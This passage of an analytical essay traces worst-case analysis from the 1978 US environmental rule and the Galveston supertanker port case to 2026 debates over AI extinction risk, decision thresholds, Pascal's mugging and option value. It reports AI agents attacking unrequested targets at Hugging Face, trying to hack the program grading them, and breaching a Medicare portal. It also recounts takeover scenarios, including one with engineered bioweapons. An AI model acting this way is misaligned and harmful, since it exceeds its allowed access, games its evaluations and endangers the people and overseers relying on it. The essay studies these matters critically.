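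To issue the permits, the Corps had to rewrite the impact statement to include a worst-case analysis. The court said explicitly that it was not barring the permits. The Corps could have found that a spill would destroy the bay's fisheries and still have approved the port. The rule could delay a project whose impact statement lacked the analysis, but it did not require the Corps to refuse a permit because of what the analysis found.

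### What happened to the port

The project was in trouble before the ruling. In August 1982, one of the private company's three partners pulled out, saying the port would take too long to complete, according to Pendergrass and Pendergrass's history of the Corps' Galveston district. By the time the court ruled in January 1983, the developers had spent more than $20 million.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers agreed to revise its statement and published its *Draft supplement to final environmental impact statement* in December 1985, almost three years after the ruling. The draft simulated 36 worst-case spills for four versions of the project. It ran to nearly 1,000 pages and described the large spills as highly unlikely. By then the oil market had collapsed, and the port was no longer worth building.

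In a master's thesis on the case, *Analysis of a Worst Case Oil Spill Requirement for a Galveston, Texas*, Meisner (1986) concluded that the Corps should have included the worst-case analysis from the start, for economic as well as environmental reasons. The delay was probably long enough for changes in oil imports and prices to make the port unviable.

It is less clear that the port would have succeeded without the delay. Developers gave up two other deep-water oil projects on the Texas coast, at Harbor Island and off Freeport, in the early 1980s as costs rose and the oil market changed. No court had ordered a worst-case analysis of either. The Galveston developers had hoped to finish by November 1984 at the latest, so even on schedule, they might have completed the port shortly before the oil market collapsed.

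An earlier analysis might also have affected the project by informing the public. In April 1980, Galveston residents voted on whether to ban ships of more than 80,000 tons with flammable cargoes from the city's waters, which would have kept out the supertankers. The proposal lost by 685 votes, so 343 switched votes would have passed it. The Corps' statement had been public for more than six months, but it didn't describe what a total loss could do to the bay. Nobody can know whether that information would have changed the result.

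### Why the government abandoned the rule

Government agencies and private parties repeatedly asked the Council to reconsider the rule. In 1983 it proposed requiring agencies to analyse a disaster only if its probability passed an initial threshold. Critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe harms. The lawyer Yost (1983) pointed out in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* that the rule already applied only in "rare but important circumstances". The Council withdrew the proposal and decided to replace the rule instead.

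Its main argument, made in 1985, was that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable. If the chance that a supertanker will lose all its oil in the bay is 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance that this will happen during a hurricane that prevents any clean-up might be 1 in a million. The chance that the hurricane will also wreck a second full tanker might be 1 in 100 million. Each scenario is worse than the one before, and none is impossible. The 1978 rule required an agency to state how unlikely its worst case was, but set no limit on how many variables the agency had to add. The Sierra Club had avoided this problem in Galveston by asking about the loss of one ship's full cargo.

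Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, told the Council that the rule had no discernible link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty. It was therefore unsurprising, he wrote, that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

The Council also complained that courts were making agencies speculate. In 1984 an appeals court ordered the Bureau of Land Management, which sprayed herbicides on federal forests, to prepare an analysis that assumed the chemicals could cause cancer. The agency had argued that this would be pure guesswork, because no credible data suggested that the herbicides could cause cancer at any dose. The Council thought such analyses took a lot of time and money and didn't help officials make decisions.

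Defenders of the rule replied that no appeals court had required a worst-case analysis unsupported by scientific evidence. The Galveston ruling supports them, since the court insisted on a base of information. The Council avoided the point in its final notice, saying it was changing the rule because the technique itself was flawed.

### The test of credible evidence

The replacement rule, published in the Federal Register (1986), kept the duties to admit gaps in information and to fill them when the cost was not exorbitant. If an agency couldn't fill a gap, its statement now had to include four things:

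1. An admission that the information was incomplete or unavailable.
2. An explanation of why the information mattered.
3. A summary of the relevant "credible scientific evidence".
4. The agency's own evaluation of the possible harm, using approaches or methods that scientists generally accepted.

Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only if the analysis had the support of credible scientific evidence, was "not based on pure conjecture", and stayed within the "rule of reason". Under that rule, which came from earlier court decisions, agencies did not have to discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

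The new test resembles Gardiner's demand that threats be credible, but it depends on evidence and sets no minimum probability. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance could pass if good evidence showed how it might happen, while a harm that somebody guessed had a one-in-ten chance could fail if nothing supported the guess. The second tanker in the hurricane would also need its own supporting evidence to pass.

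The loss of one supertanker's cargo would probably have passed under the new rule, since everyone in the Galveston case agreed that it could happen. But the Corps would have had a better argument for stopping its model at 24 hours, because the new rule called for methods that scientists already accepted, while the appeals court had asked the Corps to go beyond them.

The Council refused to define "credible scientific evidence" narrowly because the rule covered so many kinds of project. It said agencies had to include responsible opposing views as well as the evidence for their own position. It also dropped the 1978 rule's requirement to state how likely the harm was, although it encouraged agencies to do so when they had reliable figures.

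The Council received 184 comments on its proposal, including 81 from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. Most supported a change. Opponents warned that it would weaken environmental protection, and one suggested that agencies disliked worst-case analysis because they didn't want to admit the harm their favoured projects could do. The Council answered that the new approach was "less sensational" and more careful, and that reluctant agencies would find no "escape route" in it. In 1985 it had also argued, without giving evidence, that the new rule would do more to prevent disasters like the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which had killed thousands of people the previous December.

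The opponents had a point, because a danger may lack credible evidence only because nobody has studied it. An agency that wants to approve a project has little reason to look for evidence against it. The duty to obtain essential information partly addressed this, but not when the research was too expensive or nobody knew how to do it. A similar rule for AI would face the same problem. Developers would not need an agreed probability of catastrophe, but they could dispute which methods of studying catastrophic risk were generally accepted.

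### The Supreme Court and the rules after 2025

Masterman (1989) explains in *Worst Case Analysis* that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept ordering agencies to prepare worst-case analyses even after the Council repealed the 1978 rule. The court held that the duty came from NEPA and that the Council's rule had only written it down.

One case concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of 30,000 mule deer. The Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department warned that the loss could exceed 50%. The Ninth Circuit ruled that if the Forest Service could not get enough information for a reasoned assessment, it had to analyse the worst case.

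The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this view in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It found that earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty, but not through a worst-case analysis. The Council on Environmental Quality had changed its rule after considerable criticism and had given good reasons, so the Court held that courts should defer to the new rule.

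The Supreme Court also said that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the Forest Service had properly studied the effects, it could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd. Other laws do restrict what an agency may decide. The Endangered Species Act, for example, requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of an endangered species, so a finding that a project is likely to do so can block it.

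In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's 1977 order, and the Council then withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the test of credible evidence, effective April 2025. Agencies must still prepare impact statements under NEPA, which Congress amended in 2023 to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but each agency now relies on its own procedures.

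## Extinction warnings as an argument for slowing or stopping AI

A US agency that described a worst case under the 1978 rule could still approve its project. But people who warn that AI could cause human extinction usually want companies to slow or stop AI development, or governments to force them to.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He complained in posts on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that about 100 million people saw the posts. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment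 science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

### Three arguments that sound alike

Warnings like these can rest on any of three arguments, and different evidence would answer each.

| Argument | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Extinction is likely if anyone builds a superintelligence | A reliable way to give an AI the goals its developers intend |
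| Extinction has a substantial chance | Evidence that the chance is very small, or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it |
| Extinction is possible, and that is enough | Only proof that it is impossible |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the first argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Hubinger made the second in a post, where he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Scribner, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026).

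The book's claim is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, while Hubinger's figure allows for the chance that nobody does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds one within ten years, and only a superintelligence could cause extinction. Hubinger's figure then implies a more than 20% chance of extinction if somebody builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares would put that chance close to 100%.

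Only the third argument depends on worst-case reasoning. If new research cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall by 99%, but someone who thinks the mere possibility of extinction justifies slowing or stopping AI would have no reason to change position. Tokson's case for maximin is close to this argument, but it requires a "nontrivial" risk.

The word "could" makes the arguments hard to tell apart. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which fits either the second or the third argument. He added that no other human activity is as dangerous. That comparison requires some estimate of likelihood, since other activities could also kill enormous numbers of people.

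Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, made the second argument in *My views on "doom"*, a post of April 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most humans at 11%, because people might survive a takeover.

Support for the second argument extends beyond two or three alarmed researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of whom were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question covers more than extinction, so the figure for extinction alone may be lower. By contrast, the median estimate of the accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament was less than a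 twenty-fifth of Hubinger's figure, though it covered the period to 2100.

Ball objects that journalists have hardly questioned where such estimates come from. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks critics should dispute the framing instead of the numbers. But anyone deciding whether to slow AI down still needs some view of how likely the danger is, unless they accept the third argument.

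### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares reach their conclusion in roughly five steps:

1. Developers grow AI models more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what the model is aiming for.
2. Training therefore doesn't reliably produce the intended goals. Natural selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.
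3. An AI with almost any other goal could use more energy and materials, and would have a reason to stop people from interfering.
4. A superintelligence would win the resulting conflict. A beginner can't predict the moves of a strong chess program but can predict who will lose.
5. Developers can't learn from a failure that kills them, so their methods have to work the first time they face an AI that could do it.

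They conclude that governments should agree to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until people understand AI far better.

The strength of the argument depends on the chance that all its steps are right. If each of the first four steps has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, there is a 66% chance that all four are right. At 60% each, the chance is 13%. A reader who thinks each step is probably right can therefore end up much closer to Hubinger's figure than to the claim in the book's title.

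The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander has focused on whether a superintelligence will exist. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just below human ability.

The best recent evidence for the steps about goals is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident shows that training can produce behaviour developers didn't want. It is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would want to get rid of people, because the agents seem to have been after information about their own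 evaluation.

### Pinker's objections

Alexander had been trying to get the psychologist Steven Pinker to defend his doubts in public, and on 20 September he challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and repeating that most of the doom scenarios were preposterous. The two continued their exchange in writing.

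Pinker's main objection is that intelligence isn't a quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If so, a superintelligence couldn't work out a perfect weapon by thought alone. It would need to test its ideas, which would take time and give people a chance to notice.

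In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't imply a desire for power. He found it implausible that an AI could be clever enough to outwit humanity but too stupid to understand what people had asked for.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the last point by arguing that an AI might understand what people want without having been trained to want it. Pinker's objection about experiments is stronger against some routes to disaster than others. A new biological weapon would probably need laboratory work, while agents broke into Hugging Face without any.

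Alexander also attacks Pinker's forecasting record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Later models overcame those failures, and Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust Pinker's view of how capable AI will become, but they aren't evidence about whether a very capable AI would be hostile.

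Alexander and Pinker disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody that awards points to each man, Robbins (2026) observes that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Robbins writes that Pinker sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against disaster, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves.

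### Vivid scenarios and dated forecasts

In a 2010 essay, the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained that worst-case thinking "substitutes imagination for thinking, speculation for risk analysis, and fear for reason". He said it considers an action's possible harm but not its benefits, and wrongly requires anyone who supports the action to prove that the worst case can't happen. This is a good objection to the third argument, but Hubinger and the surveyed researchers did give estimates.

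Pinker also has a low opinion of the estimates. Robbins quotes him calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people worried about extinction of building chains of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

His example in November was "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the scenario's darker ending, in which an AI infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

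Details like these make a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, the chance that the AI would then use biological weapons is 30%, and the chance that it would then trigger them with a spray is 10%. The chance of all three is 0.6%. A reader who finds the full story more believable than a takeover in general is mistaken, because the story can't happen without a takeover. But even if this particular ending is unlikely, the scenario can still serve as one example of many routes to the same result.

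"AI 2027" gave dates, so other people could check its forecasts. Pinker points out that 2027, the year it gave as most likely, was about six weeks away when he wrote. But that was the forecast for AI that surpasses people, and the ending he quotes puts extinction in 2030. The median dates were also somewhat later than 2027.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also published a new forecasting model with longer timelines, which it would have had no need to do if it were only telling a frightening story.

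So far, however, these checks have tested only how fast AI improves, not whether it will kill anyone. If two people both expected rapid progress but disagree about whether a superintelligence would be hostile, rapid progress gives neither of them a reason to change their mind about hostility. Pinker wants people to bet on verifiable predictions, but nobody could collect on a bet on extinction after it happened.

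Amodei has made a forecast that people can check earlier. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers could look for that ability in a simulated network between March and September 2027. If the agents clearly failed, that would count against his view of how quickly the danger is growing, though it wouldn't settle whether AI could eventually cause extinction.

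### Worst cases on the other side

Schneier also complained that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. People who oppose halting AI development cite frightening outcomes too.

The worst case most often raised in Washington against slowing AI is that the United States slows down and China doesn't. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In January, Semafor reported his concern that autocracies could use powerful AI for repression. If such a government used AI to detect and crush every threat to its rule, its victims might never be able to remove it.

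Delaying AI could also lead to more deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths.

A third fear is that the means of stopping AI would outlast the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest international monitoring of anyone with more computing power than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Inspectors would need access to many buildings, and a government could use the same powers against its opponents. Leaving development to a few companies could concentrate power too. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes the fear that a small group in one country will decide who becomes a second-class citizen.

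Amodei gives no probability that China would win a race if American companies slowed down, or that it would use the victory to impose lasting control. Like extinction, each of these outcomes could be likely, have a substantial chance or be merely possible. Someone who rejects extinction warnings because they are speculative should ask for the same evidence for these outcomes.

| Worst case | What people use it to oppose | A finding that would weaken it |
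|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence kills everyone | Continuing as now | Developers can reliably check and set an AI's goals |
| China builds powerful AI first | Slowing down alone | China accepts limits that others can verify, or is too far behind to catch up |
| Cures come years later | Any general slowdown | AI already available can find most of the cures |
| States gain lasting control | A global ban with inspections | Inspectors need to watch only a few large data centres |

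Even people who accept the extinction warnings disagree about what to do. Some favour what Alexander calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which means leaving an AI company and warning the public, as Coxon did. Alexander opposes it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Alexander's alternative as having careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

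Buterin replies that this is practically the same plan as an openly nationalist race, with better intentions. The same worst case can therefore lead one researcher to resign and another to work faster. A researcher choosing between them needs to know how much one departure would slow a company and how much safety work a few months' lead would allow. Neither can be inferred from the size of the disaster.

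### How audiences respond

Sceptics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. He does think Coxon usefully revealed how people at the companies think.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how much various risks worried them.

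The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were considerably more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against a large distraction effect among ordinary readers, but it can't exclude a small one. When about half the people in each of two groups of 900 are worried, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to weeks of coverage like that in September 2026.

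They also didn't test whether companies become distracted. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme. He argues that the companies' preoccupation with a future "machine god" makes such ordinary security problems worse. Testing that claim would require evidence about how companies spend money and staff time, which a survey of the public can't provide.

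Frightening messages can also change what people intend and do. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples with about 27,000 people, mostly in studies of health messages. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which puts a typical person who received a frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group on the attitudes, intentions or behaviour the message was meant to encourage. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do about the danger. Extinction warnings may change behaviour less than health warnings do, because a smoker can try to stop smoking but most people who read Coxon's posts can't do much about superintelligence.

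Warnings can also provoke opposition. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of posts after Coxon's resignation that accused people like him of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston found that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the backlash, and that its arguments had won over several politicians and gained influence in the White House. He also acknowledges that well-funded groups are working to spread warnings about AI.

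### What the warnings changed

The clearest immediate response to the September warnings came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who, after Hubinger's statement, called on senators to meet about the danger. A meeting can lead to legislation, but it doesn't by itself limit what anyone may build.

Scribner's article, published the day after that statement, lists proposals that Congress was already considering, including a permanent ban on superintelligence and three narrower bills: the Stop Rogue AI Act, the AI Guardrails Act and the Secure AI Development Act. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted these proposals, but earlier extinction warnings may have, particularly in the case of the ban.

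The most forceful US action in the article also came earlier, in June, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. Those changes allowed it back, and they are much easier to check than whether the danger of extinction has passed.

Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier within a week of Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

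- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek a similar agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The public alarm may have affected when he published the essay, but he had already called in June for regulation modelled on aviation, with technical testing of the most advanced models. His November proposals for legislation and Anthropic's pause in releases extended that approach.

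Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why Amodei should set the speed of AI development, since his company was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the essay. Karpf's concern would remain even if every warning were sincere, because a company that helps set the limit has an interest in a limit that suits its own schedule. Binding rules written by a legislature would partly address this concern.

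### What would make them relent

If no discovery could change a person's demand, their worst case isn't constraining in the sense used here, however sincerely they believe it. A discovery could change Yudkowsky and Soares's demand for a ban. Their claim covers superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding, so a much better understanding of how to set an AI's goals would remove the reason for a ban. They haven't proposed a test for when that understanding is good enough, and they doubt that experiments on weaker systems could prove it is.

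Hubinger's statement gives a probability but doesn't say how low it would have to be for him to accept development. Suppose his threshold is 1%. Evidence that lowered his estimate from 10% to 2% would then leave his position unchanged, but further evidence that lowered it to 0.5% would reverse it. A legislator who knew his threshold could ask which safeguards might reduce the risk to that level.

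Pinker hasn't named an ability that would make him take extinction seriously, even though AI has passed several limits he once expected. He could fairly say his objections concern motives as well as abilities. In that case, the relevant evidence would be an AI that kept seeking power across many different tests when no one had trained or told it to.

Amodei has gone furthest in explaining why he changed his mind. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He says that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would change that belief.

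## How likelihood, reversibility and the cost of protection change the answer

People who won't say what evidence would change their minds about AI may still be able to say how likely a disaster would have to be before they would pay to prevent it. That threshold depends on how bad the disaster would be, what the protection costs, how well it works, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

### The break-even probability

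Suppose a protection costs C and removes a fraction e of the chance of a loss L. If the chance without protection is p, the protection lowers it by ep and saves epL on average. It is worth buying if epL is greater than C, which means that p must be greater than

C / (eL)

The break-even probability is the chance of a loss at which protection is worth exactly what it costs. If protection costs 1 and halves the chance of losing 1,000, the break-even probability is 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%. Two people who put the chance at 1% and 10% should both buy the protection, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. If one of them put it at 0.1%, they would need to, because that estimate is below the break-even probability.

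| Cost | Share of the chance removed | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 100,000 | 0.002% |

Making a safeguard ten times less effective weakens the case for it as much as making it ten times more expensive. Public arguments about AI mostly concern the size and likelihood of the loss, but a cheap safeguard that hardly works can be as poor value as an expensive one.

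The formula also works for human extinction if someone assigns the loss a finite value. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) cites Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion. At that value, a $1 billion measure that halved the chance of extinction would break even if the initial chance were about 1 in 300,000.

As L grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero. If L is infinite, any chance above zero justifies any finite cost, so likelihood stops mattering, as it does under maximin. The expected loss can also become infinite unintentionally. Phillips-Robins describes the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which combines common assumptions about how people value consumption with a fat-tailed probability distribution, in which extreme outcomes are relatively likely. If the tail is fat enough, the expected loss from a catastrophe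 is infinite, and society should give up almost all its income to avoid the risk. Phillips-Robins replies that extinction sets a limit on the loss, but concedes that the result then depends heavily on where we put that limit.

An infinite loss can also justify the opposite action. Phillips-Robins points out that AI might destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases, and that research on new pathogens might cause the next pandemic or help to stop it. Suppose releasing an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, while withholding it has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction by leaving humanity without a defence it needs. If extinction is an infinite loss, both choices have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses can't rank them, even though releasing the system is a thousand times more dangerous. If the loss is finite, however large, withholding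 the system has the lower expected loss.

### Pascal's mugging

An enormous but finite loss causes nearly the same trouble. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write down with all the atoms in the universe. The threat is almost certainly false, but the number of victims is so large that even a minuscule chance of saving them seems worth five dollars.

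Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that a chance of infinite reward was a good enough reason to believe in God. In *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, compared with the one day Pascal would give up, and he hands over the wallet. The mugger succeeds because he chooses the size of the reward after hearing the probability.

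The problem of Pascal's mugging can arise without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger asks for a pint of beer in a pub and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it.

One reply philosophers have offered is that value has an upper limit, so the mugger can't keep raising the offer. With a limit of a million happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find a similar limit on bad outcomes especially hard to accept, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when it follows many others.

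A serious danger can consist of many tiny chances, so a rule that ignores every chance below some cut-off can miss it. If a mugger might hit you at any of a quadrillion instants, the chance for each instant is negligible, but you would still be wise to step back. Kokotajlo (2018) adds in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that rejecting mainstream work for the long-term future because its chance of success is tiny would usually also mean rejecting fastening a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors.

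Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of weighing tiny probabilities against huge payoffs has a consequence that is hard to accept. In their example, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything. You must either refuse a trade that offers ten times as much for a tiny extra risk, or accept a gamble that will almost certainly leave you with nothing. You can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

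Two other replies concern the evidence and are more useful for policy. Phillips-Robins argues that a claim should become less believable as it gets more extravagant. If promising ten times as much makes the mugger a hundred times less credible, each tenfold increase cuts the expected gain by a factor of ten. Similarly, an estimate that a policy will save ten lives may be sound, but one that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. Phillips-Robins therefore wants government agencies to calculate costs and benefits, and also to make a plausible case in words whenever the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

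In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) reply that there could be many muggers. A second stranger might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this is less likely than the first mugger keeping his promise, so the two possibilities cancel out. This doesn't justify ignoring every small risk. The exhaust from one car trip might make the world slightly better or slightly worse, but we have evidence that harm is more likely, so they don't cancel out.

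The same reasoning weakens the argument that AI should stop because extinction is merely possible. AI might also prevent extinction, so anyone making that argument needs evidence about which outcome is more likely. This reasoning doesn't weaken Hubinger's argument, because a 10% chance of extinction is far above any plausible break-even probability for a moderately effective protection. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They conclude that democratic governments can't set policy using an argument based on all future generations, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

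### What waiting is worth

The break-even formula assumes that someone has to decide now. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this can make irreversible actions look better than they are. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their idea with a forest that a developer could turn into farmland. The developer knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest's species might be worth. The developer can preserve the forest this year and still clear it next year, but can't do the reverse. Preserving it therefore has an extra benefit, called the option value, because the developer can learn more before choosing.

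Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Suppose a company can release an AI model with a 90% chance of a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 200. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11, so the company would do better not to release it, which is worth 0. But suppose the company can also wait for a test that shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, and waiting causes a loss of 2. It would then release the model only if it was safe, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7.

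| Situation | Release now | Test first | Never release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent release, perfect test | −11 | 7 | 0 | Test first |
| Withdrawal cuts the loss to 10, perfect test | 8 | 7 | 0 | Release now |
| Permanent release, test catches half the bad cases | −11 | −3 | 0 | Never release |

If the company can withdraw the model early enough to limit the loss to 10, releasing it now is worth 9 − 1, or 8, which is better than waiting for the test. If the release is permanent and the test misses half the dangerous models, there is still a 5% chance of losing 200, and waiting is worth −3. Waiting is better than never releasing only if the test catches more than 65% of dangerous models.

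Releasing a model's weights openly is permanent. A release is easier to reverse when the model stays on the company's own servers, but only if the company notices the harm in time. Withdrawing the model doesn't take back instructions that an attacker has already copied.

Waiting also has no option value unless people learn something that could change the decision. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, and that wait has option value only if staff spend it looking for a reason not to go ahead.

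Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Researchers can learn some things about an AI model by studying it in private, but they may discover how people will misuse it only after some people have access. In that case, a small, reversible release may be better than waiting or releasing the model to everyone.

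Waiting can be irreversible too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree and warns that a delay can miss an important window. According to the OECD, both acting and waiting have irreversible effects in climate policy, because a government can't recover the money it spends on controlling emissions or undo the warming that happens while it waits for better science.

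In the company's case, the model might also help defenders repair software. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack during the wait, that the attack would cause a loss of 200, and that releasing the model now would prevent it. Waiting for the perfect test is then worth 7 − 20, or −13. Never releasing the model is worth −20 at best, so releasing it now, at −11, is the least bad choice. Releasing now becomes better than waiting once the chance of an attack passes 9%.

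The OECD found few attempts to measure option value. One study of tropical forests in Costa Rica concluded that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. An AI developer may likewise gain more from better estimates of harm than from a more elaborate theory of the value of waiting.

### The British test of gross disproportion

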